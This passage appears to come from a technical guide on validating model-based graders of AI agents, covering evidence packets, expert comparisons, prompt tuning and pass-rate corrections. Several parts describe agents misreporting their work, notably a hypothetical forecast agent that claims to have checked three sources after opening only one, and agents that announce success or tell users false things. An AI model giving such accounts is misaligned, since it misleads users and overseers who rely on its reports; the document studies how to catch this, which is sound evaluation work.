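*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that receive photographs and screenshots from a simulated user and act on them in simulated apps, for example by adding an event from a poster to a calendar. A program scores how close the final database is to the expected one, from 0 to 1. A model-based grader also reads the whole conversation, including the tool calls, their results and the images, and passes a run only if it meets five criteria. Among runs that scored at least 0.8 on the database,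 the grader failed 52 percent of GPT-5.4's and 48 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's.

A stricter comparison of databases would have caught some of those failures, because a score of 0.8 still allows a misread name or an extra entry. Other failures, such as telling the user something false, may not change the database at all.

Ma and colleagues kept the agent's messages in the transcript but told the grader to trust tool results and the state of the database, not the agent's claims about them. This preserves the order of events, which a criterion about conduct may depend on, and stops an agent from earning a pass by announcing success, but it doesn't shorten the transcript.

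Extraction can also drop details the grader needs. In one EVIDENT task, an agent recommended a piece of furniture and described its round top and slim legs. The product photograph showed both, and the human annotator accepted the answer. But the extraction step had left those details out of its record, so all three graders marked the answer as unsupported. Agreement with people was lowest on tasks that depend on pictures. For the main grader it was 86 percent on those tasks, compared with 95 percent on tasks about matching the user's words to the labels on a site.

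You et al. warn that a flawed extraction constrains every later judgement. The verification step receives only what the earlier steps passed on, so its result can be wrong even when the check is thorough. A grader that can go back to the original is safer, as long as it detects that something is missing.

Agreement statistics may hide grading errors caused by a wrong reference answer. Suppose 5 of 100 reference answers are out of date, and both the grader and the experts mark by comparing each answer with its reference. Both will fail up-to-date answers to those five questions and pass outdated ones, so their marks will match and kappa will be high. The agreement between GPT-4 and people that Badshah and colleagues report can't rule out such errors, because both used the same references.

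A list of required evidence can mislead in the same way if the grader applies it too rigidly. An EVIDENT agent had to find out whether a storm warning was active for Oklahoma City. It used the weather site's search box and correctly answered that there was none. The human annotator accepted this, but two of the three graders failed it because the agent hadn't opened the city's alerts page.

### What the experts should see

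Whoever runs the comparison also has to decide whether to show the experts exactly what the grader sees or something more.

Ma and colleagues matched the information. Three experts marked 100 runs from the grader's own instructions, the success criteria and the list of database changes, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.78, and the grader's kappa with their majority was 0.71. The grader passed only 2 of the 56 runs that the majority failed, but it failed 12 of the 44 that the majority passed. As the grader and the experts had the same information, these differences reflect how they judged it. (The shortfall is larger than 0.78 and 0.71 suggest, because the grader had the easier comparison, with a majority instead of a single expert.)

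In the SAGE study, the human raters saw reference answers that the grader did not. In EVIDENT, the annotators could look at the original photographs, while the grader's last step worked only from extracted text. A disagreement in these studies may mean that the grader judged badly or that it lacked a fact it needed.

Showing the experts the same information as the grader tests the grader's judgement, and showing them more also tests whether the grader had enough evidence. In the furniture task, a careful annotator who saw only the extracted text would have marked the claims about the table's legs as unsupported, just as the graders did. The study would then have recorded perfect agreement on those claims even though the marks were wrong.

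A team can get both results from the same experts by having them mark each run first from the grader's material, then again after reading the full record. The order matters because the experts can't disregard the full record once they have read it. Their first mark may influence their second, so a separate panel would be better if the team can afford one.

Here is a hypothetical result for 100 runs:

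| Comparison | Matching marks |
|---|---|
| Grader with experts who saw the same evidence | 90 |
| Experts' first marks with their second marks | 90 |
| Grader with experts who saw the full record | 82 |

The experts changed their marks on ten runs. The grader had agreed with their first mark on nine of these and disagreed on one, so the number of runs on which the grader and experts agree fell from 90 to 82 (90 − 9 + 1). The ten changed marks suggest that improving the evidence would help about as much as rewording the grader's prompt. A team that saw only the 82 might spend weeks on the prompt.

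The second set of marks should be the standard for deciding whether to rely on the grader, because users care whether the work is good, not whether it looked good from a selection of the evidence. The first set is useful for finding what to fix.

### An evidence packet for one criterion

An evidence packet is the material a grader receives for one criterion. Suppose an agent writes a sales forecast for a new drug and ends by saying that it checked the company's annual report, a registry of clinical trials and an analyst's note. The rubric requires the agent to have opened every source it claims to have checked, but the log shows that it opened only one of the three.

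A grader with the raw transcript could easily miss this. All three names appear in the search results near the start of the run, so a quick look for each name would find it. The agent's confident summary comes at the end, after pages of other text. This packet makes the facts much harder to miss:

| Part of the packet | Content | Pointer to the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The agent opened every source that it claims to have checked | Rubric, criterion 6 |
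| Agent's claim, not evidence | "I checked the annual report, the trial registry and an analyst's note" | Final message, step 19 |
| Annual report | The agent opened it, and the tool returned the full text | Tool call and result, step 7 |
| Trial registry | It appeared in the search results, but the agent never tried to open it | Search results, step 4 |
| Analyst's note | The agent tried to open it, and the site refused access | Tool call and error, step 9 |
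| Coverage | The log is complete and contains 11 tool calls, 2 of which tried to open a source | Full log, steps 1–19 |
| If evidence is missing | Answer "cannot assess" and name the missing item | Marking instructions |

The correct mark is a fail. The packet includes the agent's claim because the criterion is about that claim, but labels it so that the grader doesn't count it as proof.

The coverage line is necessary because an excerpt can't show that something didn't happen. If the packet contained only step 7, it would show that the agent opened the annual report, but nothing about the other two sources. The grader can conclude that the agent never opened the registry only if the packet also states that a person or program searched the whole log. If the log had a gap between steps 10 and 14, the right answer would be "cannot assess".

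The pointers let an expert or the grader return to the original and read the surrounding steps. They also make disagreements quicker to settle. If an expert passes this run because step 9 shows the analyst's note loading, the team can open step 9 and check whether it does.

The grader needs a different packet for each criterion. If the rubric also asks whether the forecast's figure for current sales is accurate, the grader needs the sentence from the report and the matching passage from the company's accounts, but not the log. The run might pass this criterion even if the agent gave a false account of its research, and separate packets let the grader record both results.

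A program can fill in most of the packet for criterion 6 by listing the calls that opened a page and their results. For a fixed list of sources with known addresses, the program could also decide the criterion without a model. A model becomes useful for working out which page the agent means when it refers to a source loosely, as in "the regulator's data".

A model that selects the evidence should look for material that counts against the agent's claim as well as material that supports it. A packet built only from supporting passages would bias the grader toward accepting the claim. Nam and colleagues reduce this risk by not letting the extraction step compare what it records with the final answer. The graders used by Wei and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues can also request more screenshots or inspect the environment, so they may find evidence that the first selection missed.

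## Improving a grader that disagrees with experts and correcting its scores

When a grader and the experts give a report different marks, the grader may be wrong, but the experts may also have made a mistake, the criterion may allow both marks, or the grader may not have been given a fact it needed. Each cause needs a different fix, so a team should read the disagreements before changing the grader's prompt.

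### Sorting the disagreements

The 100 research reports produced 15 disagreements. Here is a hypothetical breakdown:

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to change | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The deciding fact is not in the material the grader received | The grader's material | 3 |
| Expert error | The experts change their mark when they reread the report | The label | 2 |
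| Vague criterion | Careful experts still defend different marks | The wording, then the labels | 4 |
| Grader too lenient or too strict | The criterion is clear, the evidence was there, and the experts stand by their mark | The prompt, the pass threshold or the grader model | 6 |

A better prompt could fix only six of these 15. It makes sense to check the rows in order, because we can't conclude that the grader is too lenient until we have ruled out the other three explanations.

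The experts should reread the reports on which they and the grader disagreed, mixed with some on which they agreed, without knowing which mark came from the grader. If they reread only the disagreements, every mark they change creates a match, so agreement can only rise. For example, if they and the grader agreed on 85 of 100 reports, correcting two expert errors among the other 15 would raise agreement from 85 to 87 percent. But the experts may also have made errors among the 85, and correcting those would lower agreement.

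Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, used a grader that compared answers to spoken-language questions with reference answers. They checked it against 93 answers that people had graded and, by reading the disagreements, found two errors on the expert side. One reference listed only one of two properties named in the recording, so fuller answers counted as wrong. In the other case, someone had marked an answer wrong although it matched the reference word for word. Fixing both errors raised agreement only from 87 to 88 of the 93, so most of the disagreements had some other cause.

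They also found a larger fault that no agreement statistic would have revealed. Their program never called the grader on the main test set and compared text strings instead, so "thirty-two degrees Celsius" counted as wrong when the reference answer was "32 °C". Fixing this raised measured accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

Missing evidence is harder to spot, because a reader who knows the right answer tends to see it in the material. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly automatic test for a model-based grader that reviews AI agents' code changes at Meta. A second model reads the same material as the grader, plus the eventual outcome, such as whether the change passed its tests. It then either explains the outcome from the grader's material or abstains.

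In one set of 85 code changes, 13 failed hidden tests. The second model abstained on 12 of those 13 and on none of the 72 that passed. Engineers who reviewed 56 changes from the same study, without knowing the outcomes, also missed nearly all the failures. Rewording the grader's prompt would have helped little, because the failures were visible only in the tests.

The second model was less useful for finding wrong labels. When Shahidi and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in another set, it set aside 13 of the 24 good changes relabeled "bad" but accepted 19 of the 22 bad changes relabeled "good".

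For the last row of the table, the team needs to know which way the grader errs, which the overall agreement rate doesn't show. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, a study of compressed financial models, the two graders agreed with the human labeller on 91.4 and 90.0 percent of answers. When they disagreed with the human, DeepSeek tended to reject answers and Claude tended to accept them.

If the pattern is less obvious, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) proposes a statistical model that can test whether features such as an answer's length predict the gap between grader and human. The paper recommends correcting for the number of features tested. Without this correction, about two out of 40 irrelevant features would look significant at the 5 percent level by chance.

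### What happened when researchers changed the grader

The natural response to a poor grader is to give it more detailed instructions. At RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested this on four sets of work that experts had scored: school essays, replies to harmful requests, biology answers, and agents' attempts to order DNA sequences. They compared five ways of applying a rubric, with five models as graders. The table averages the error over the five models, as a share of the scoring scale:

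| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One call for each item on the rubric | – | – | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| A model splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria | 0.16 | 0.26 | – | – |
| A program searches for the best prompt | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

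The plain rubric was best or joint best everywhere except in biology, where separate calls did better. That advantage comes from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.26 to 0.16. The other four models had an average error of 0.14 with either method.

Dev and colleagues' main result, that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, is weaker evidence for simple rubrics because it compares their graders with older or smaller models that used the same rubric. It therefore measures the benefit of a better model. The models they tested are also no longer current, and newer ones may handle elaborate rubrics better.

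The automatic prompt search did badly, probably because of its training material. Expert labels were scarce, so one model wrote artificial answers aimed at a given score and another checked the scores. Dev and colleagues suspect the search overfitted to these answers. On the DNA orders, four of the five models ended up with the same average error, 0.188, which suggests the new prompt made them give nearly every attempt the same score.

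Automatic rewriting worked better at Meta, where Shahidi and colleagues used the test results of real code changes as labels. A model read each disagreement and proposed edits to the grader's prompt, pairing every new reason to fail a change with a new reason to pass one. On 85 held-out tasks, where the grader also had a reference solution, Scott's pi rose from 0.36 to 0.60. Changing only the pass threshold, even to the best value for those tasks, would have raised it to just 0.42. Only 13 of the tasks were failures, but the gain persisted each time the grader marked them all again.

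Changing the scoring scale has a smaller effect. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. The ICC compares the students' average score for each item with the models' average:

| Scale | ICC | Average error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
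| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–100 scale did better on sentence similarity, and the 0–10 scale did better on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The 0–5 scale's lead over 0–100 is slight, and it doesn't show that fewer levels help, because raters could give fractions on every scale. The students also switched scales whenever the models did, so the difference may come partly from how people use the scales.

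The type of task mattered far more. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.91 for sentence similarity but only 0.52 for MT-Bench. But MT-Bench also had the smallest average error of the six benchmarks, 0.085, so its low ICC may partly reflect answers that varied little in quality. A team that grades open-ended reports should therefore expect agreement closer to 0.52 than to the overall 0.85, whichever scale it picks.

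Some changes that seem sensible don't improve a grader and may make it worse. Nesterenko and colleagues told their grader not to reward long answers, and agreement fell from 92 to 89 percent. They report that the grader began to treat length as evidence of correctness instead of checking the fact. Removing the recording's transcript, which the instructions never mentioned, lowered agreement from 94 to 90 percent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning brought no improvement and left almost a fifth of the answers without a readable verdict. With 93 answers, a drop of three or four points is only three or four answers and could be chance. But none of the changes showed the expected improvement, and the team would not have known that without a labelled sample.

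Adding expert-marked examples to the prompt has worked better, although the tests are small. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 labelled answers as training material and 10 as the test. The average closeness of the grader's scores to the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The grader's bias on completeness shrank from −0.12 to −0.08.

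*Who judges the judges?* (2026) tried five examples per criterion with four small models on 44 cases. Agreement rose by 5 to 12 points for three of the models. It did not rise for the fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, because a gain of 44 points on one criterion offset losses on others, including a loss of 30 points on human oversight. Checking only overall agreement would have missed these changes.

### Why repeated tuning flatters the grader

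Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 reports, and every prompt would agree with the experts on 85 percent of reports in the long run. On any 100 reports, each prompt's measured agreement will typically differ from 85 percent by about 3.6 points by chance. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 92 percent on average. The team will pick that prompt and report 92 percent, although the prompt is no better than the others. In practice, different prompts make many of the same errors, so the inflation is smaller, but the team also rewrites each prompt to fix errors it has just seen, which increases the inflation.

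Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, kept the labels they needed to detect this. They wanted a grader to score how faithfully models turn structured data into sentences, and they tuned its prompt on 540 human-scored outputs with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the grader. They then ran the final prompt with several models on those outputs and on 108 fresh ones. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa with the human scores:

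| Grader | 540 tuning outputs | 108 fresh outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Only DeepSeek, the model for which Kochelka and colleagues had written the prompt, got much worse on the fresh outputs. The other graders held steady, so the fresh outputs can't simply have been harder. The researchers switched to Kimi, which was nearly as good as Claude and much cheaper.

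DeepSeek came last of the five even on the tuning outputs. The team learned from comparing several models that better graders were available, and results on the fresh outputs suggested that even DeepSeek's 0.56 was inflated.

### Correcting the pass rate

Even a grader that still makes mistakes after these improvements can give a sound average. If a team knows how often the grader wrongly passes and wrongly fails reports, it can estimate the true pass rate from the grader's. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect.

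Suppose the research-report grader marks 1,000 new reports and passes 72 percent. Some of those passes are good reports that it recognised, and the rest are bad reports that it let through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Gathering the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

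Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

On the first 100 reports, sensitivity was 75/80 = 0.9375 and specificity was 10/20 = 0.50. The corrected rate is (0.72 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.9375 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.4375 = 0.50, which is 22 points below the grader's 72 percent. As a check, if half of 1,000 reports were good, the grader would pass about 469 of the 500 good ones and 250 of the 500 bad ones, for a total of 719, or about 72 percent.

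But the specificity of 0.50 comes from only 20 reports that the experts failed, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.30 to 0.70. The corrected rate would be 8 percent with a specificity of 0.30 and 66 percent with a specificity of 0.70.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that combines the uncertainty from all the sources. Apart from small adjustments for limited samples, it rests on this variance:

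variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/F + t² × sens(1 − sens)/P] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n reports, t is the corrected rate, and F and P are the numbers of expert fails and passes in the calibration sample. For the 1,000 reports, the adjusted interval runs from 22 to 73 percent. Almost nine tenths of the variance comes from having only 20 expert fails, so running the grader on another 10,000 reports would hardly narrow the interval. With 200 expert fails and the same specificity, the interval would run from 39 to 63 percent.

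Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a labelling budget between passes and fails. For this grader, the best split under their variance formula is about two fails for every pass, but the sample had one fail for every four passes. With 67 fails and 33 passes, the margin would shrink from about 26 points either way to about 18. A team can't know which reports are fails until the experts have marked them, but it can use reports that experts failed in earlier work. If it looks for fails only among the reports that the grader failed, it will overestimate specificity.

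In 10,000 simulated evaluations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, Lee and colleagues' interval contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except near the few true rates where the two kinds of error cancel out. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues' intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95 to 99 percent of trials, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

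The correction may not be worth making. Lee and colleagues examined seven graders on the Arena data, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat a simple average of the human labels. The same is true of the research reports. If experts marked a random 100 of the 1,000 new reports and the team ignored the grader, the margin would be about 10 points instead of 26.

With few human labels, a team can reduce the variance of its estimates by ruling out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's two error rates together, choosing the values that make all the observed marks most likely. Each error rate is restricted to a range that the human-labelled sample supports. This lowers the variance but introduces a little bias if the range misses the true value.

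On two real datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe replies, this method lowered the mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) by up to about 9 percent. Letting the error rates vary with the grader's stated confidence lowered it by up to about 30 percent. Since this error falls roughly in proportion to the number of expert labels, the largest reductions match the effect of collecting about 10 and 40 percent more labels. In the theoretical analysis, which fixes each error rate at a single value, the bias from a wrong value does not shrink as more labels are added, so the method suits teams with few labels.

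### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach skips the error rates and measures the grader's average mistake directly. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference. For the 1,000 new reports, it might go like this:

1. The grader marks all 1,000 reports and passes 72 percent.
2. Experts mark a random 100 of them and pass 53. The grader had passed 75 of the same 100.
3. The average difference, expert minus grader, is 53 − 75 = −22 points.
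4. Adding this to the grader's overall rate gives 72 − 22 = 50 percent.

The experts' marks alone would have given 53 percent. But the grader passed 75 percent of the random sample and only 72 percent of all the reports, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than the rest. The method uses the grader to adjust for this difference.

How much this helps depends on the grader. With the weak one here, the margin is still about 10 points either way, no better than with the experts alone. A grader that got 90 percent of passes and 90 percent of fails right would reduce it to about 7, as much as doubling the number of expert marks. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight:

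estimate = experts' rate on the sample + weight × (grader's rate on all reports − grader's rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the grader's scores. PPI++ uses the weight that minimises the variance. For the weak grader, that weight is about 0.5 and reduces the margin to about 9 points. If the grader is useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the experts' average.

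Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, applied the method to their employer's commercial product, which lets AI models search scientific papers. An agent answered 179 biomedical questions with web search alone and again with Redpine added. A grader, Claude Sonnet 5, counted how many of the required claims each answer stated. Adding Redpine raised the share of required claims stated by 10.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 5.8 to 14.2).

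Three experts with doctorates then marked the answers to 22 random questions, and each marked six more alone. The corrected gain was 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +33.0. The correction raised the estimate, but the interval still includes no gain. The grader rated the two answers equal on 88 of the 179 questions. The experts marked only two of those 88, so each of the two had to represent 44 questions, which is the main reason the interval is so wide.

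The size of the correction also depends on how the experts' marks are weighted. On the 22 random questions, the gain was 29.9 points by the grader's scores and 24.9 by the experts' marks, so the simple recipe would give 10.0 + (24.9 − 29.9) = 5.0 points. Dorm and Vesterbacka also used the extra questions and weighted them to represent the full set, which is better practice. But a buyer can learn little about the size of the benefit from a result that can move from 5 to 15.5 points. Dorm and Vesterbacka conclude that the experts confirm the direction of the benefit and that its size rests on the grader's estimate. They have published the answers and the grader's verdicts but not the experts' labels, so outsiders can't recalculate the correction.

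The researchers are cautious about the grader's quality despite their commercial interest. Its average kappa with an expert was 0.59, compared with 0.48 between two experts, and it beat all three experts in the alternative annotator test. They warn that this test gets easier as experts disagree more, and describe the result as alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it. They had decided beforehand to call the grader adequate only if the experts' Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.80 on whether an answer states a claim. It was 0.53, so they did not judge whether the grader was adequate. Doubt about the experts' reliability also applies to the corrected gain, because prediction-powered inference moves the estimate towards what these experts would have said about all the answers, including their mistakes.

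### When a correction makes the estimate worse

Both methods assume that something measured on the labelled sample also holds for the new outputs. For prediction-powered inference, this is the average difference between expert and grader, which changes with prevalence. In the first 100 research reports, the experts passed 80 and the grader 85, a difference of −5 points. If the team reused that difference for the new batch, it would correct the grader's 72 percent to 67, although the true rate is about 50. The correction is too small because the new batch contains more bad reports for the grader to pass by mistake. The experts' sample must therefore come from the batch being evaluated.

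The Rogan–Gladen correction copes with this change, because it needs only stable sensitivity and specificity. But these can differ from one system to the next, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows with questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Fiedler compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using Mistral Large as the grader. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals:

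| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Grader's raw marks | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

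In biology, the raw marks favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction made the error more than twice as large. If both models have the same error rates, the correction divides the raw gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1. For Qwen that quantity was 0.38, so the gap went from −12.7 to about −33. Dividing by a positive number smaller than 1 enlarges a gap but cannot reverse it, so the correction could not have fixed the ranking.

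The assumption of equal error rates was badly wrong, because the same quantity was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, barely better than guessing. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead.

Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals, before applying any correction, and making weaker claims when either measure is low or differs between systems. That would have given clear warning in biology, but in mathematics the difference between the two models' error rates was within the margin of error, and the shared correction still produced a false lead of 8.9 points. When two systems are nearly tied, even a small difference in the grader's error rates between them can decide which scores higher, so each system needs its own expert labels.

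The same problem can distort an experiment on a single model. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models describe data less faithfully when the data contradict the models' prior knowledge. On a five-point scale, false data lowered the score by 0.05 points with Kimi as the grader and by 0.18 with DeepSeek. But compared with human scores of the same outputs, Kimi's scores were too high by 0.35 points on true data and by 0.16 on false data. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the drop found with Kimi, and the researchers conclude that they can't cleanly separate the effect from the grader's bias.

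### What to re-measure, and when

Meta's experience shows how quickly a grader can become outdated. Engineers had tuned a grader to review code changes from an agent that makes software run faster, and then the agent's workflow changed. Shahidi and colleagues retuned the grader on 125 more changes, using as labels whether each change had eventually been merged or abandoned. They tested both versions on changes that neither had been tuned on:

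| Test set | Scott's pi, old grader | Scott's pi, retuned grader |
|---|---|---|
| 17 changes from the current workflow | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 16 changes from older workflows | 0.50 | −0.02 |

Each grader did well only on the kind of work it was tuned for. The samples are very small, and the 95 percent interval for the gain on current changes runs from 0.00 to 0.74. Merging is also an imperfect sign of quality, since teams abandon good changes that duplicate other work. Still, a team that kept quoting the old grader's 0.50 would have relied on a grader that did little better than chance on its current work.

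Replacing the grader can make scores jump even if the systems under test stay the same. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, switching the grader from DeepSeek to Claude raised scores by 4 to 15 points, although every significant effect of the data used to guide the compression stayed significant and kept its direction. A team that changes graders should therefore regrade the old outputs before comparing them with new ones.

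What needs measuring again depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to re-measure | New expert marks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grader model or prompt | Sensitivity and specificity on the existing test sample | None, unless the team has already tuned on that sample |
| System under test | Sensitivity and specificity on a random sample of the new system's outputs | Yes |
| Subject or type of task | Sensitivity and specificity for the new subject | Yes |
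| Wording of a criterion | Human-human agreement, then the grader's agreement with the new labels | Yes, for that criterion |
| Share of good outputs | Kappa and the corrected pass rate | A few, to confirm that the error rates haven't moved |
| No known change | Agreement on a small random sample, at regular intervals | Yes |

The routine check in the last row can catch only large changes. If agreement was 85 percent and a new sample of 50 reports shows 70 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from 56 to 81 percent, so the drop is probably real. Fifty reports are too few to distinguish a fall to 80 percent from chance. A team that needs to detect smaller changes can pool several months of checks, as long as the grader, the criteria and the systems under test have stayed the same.
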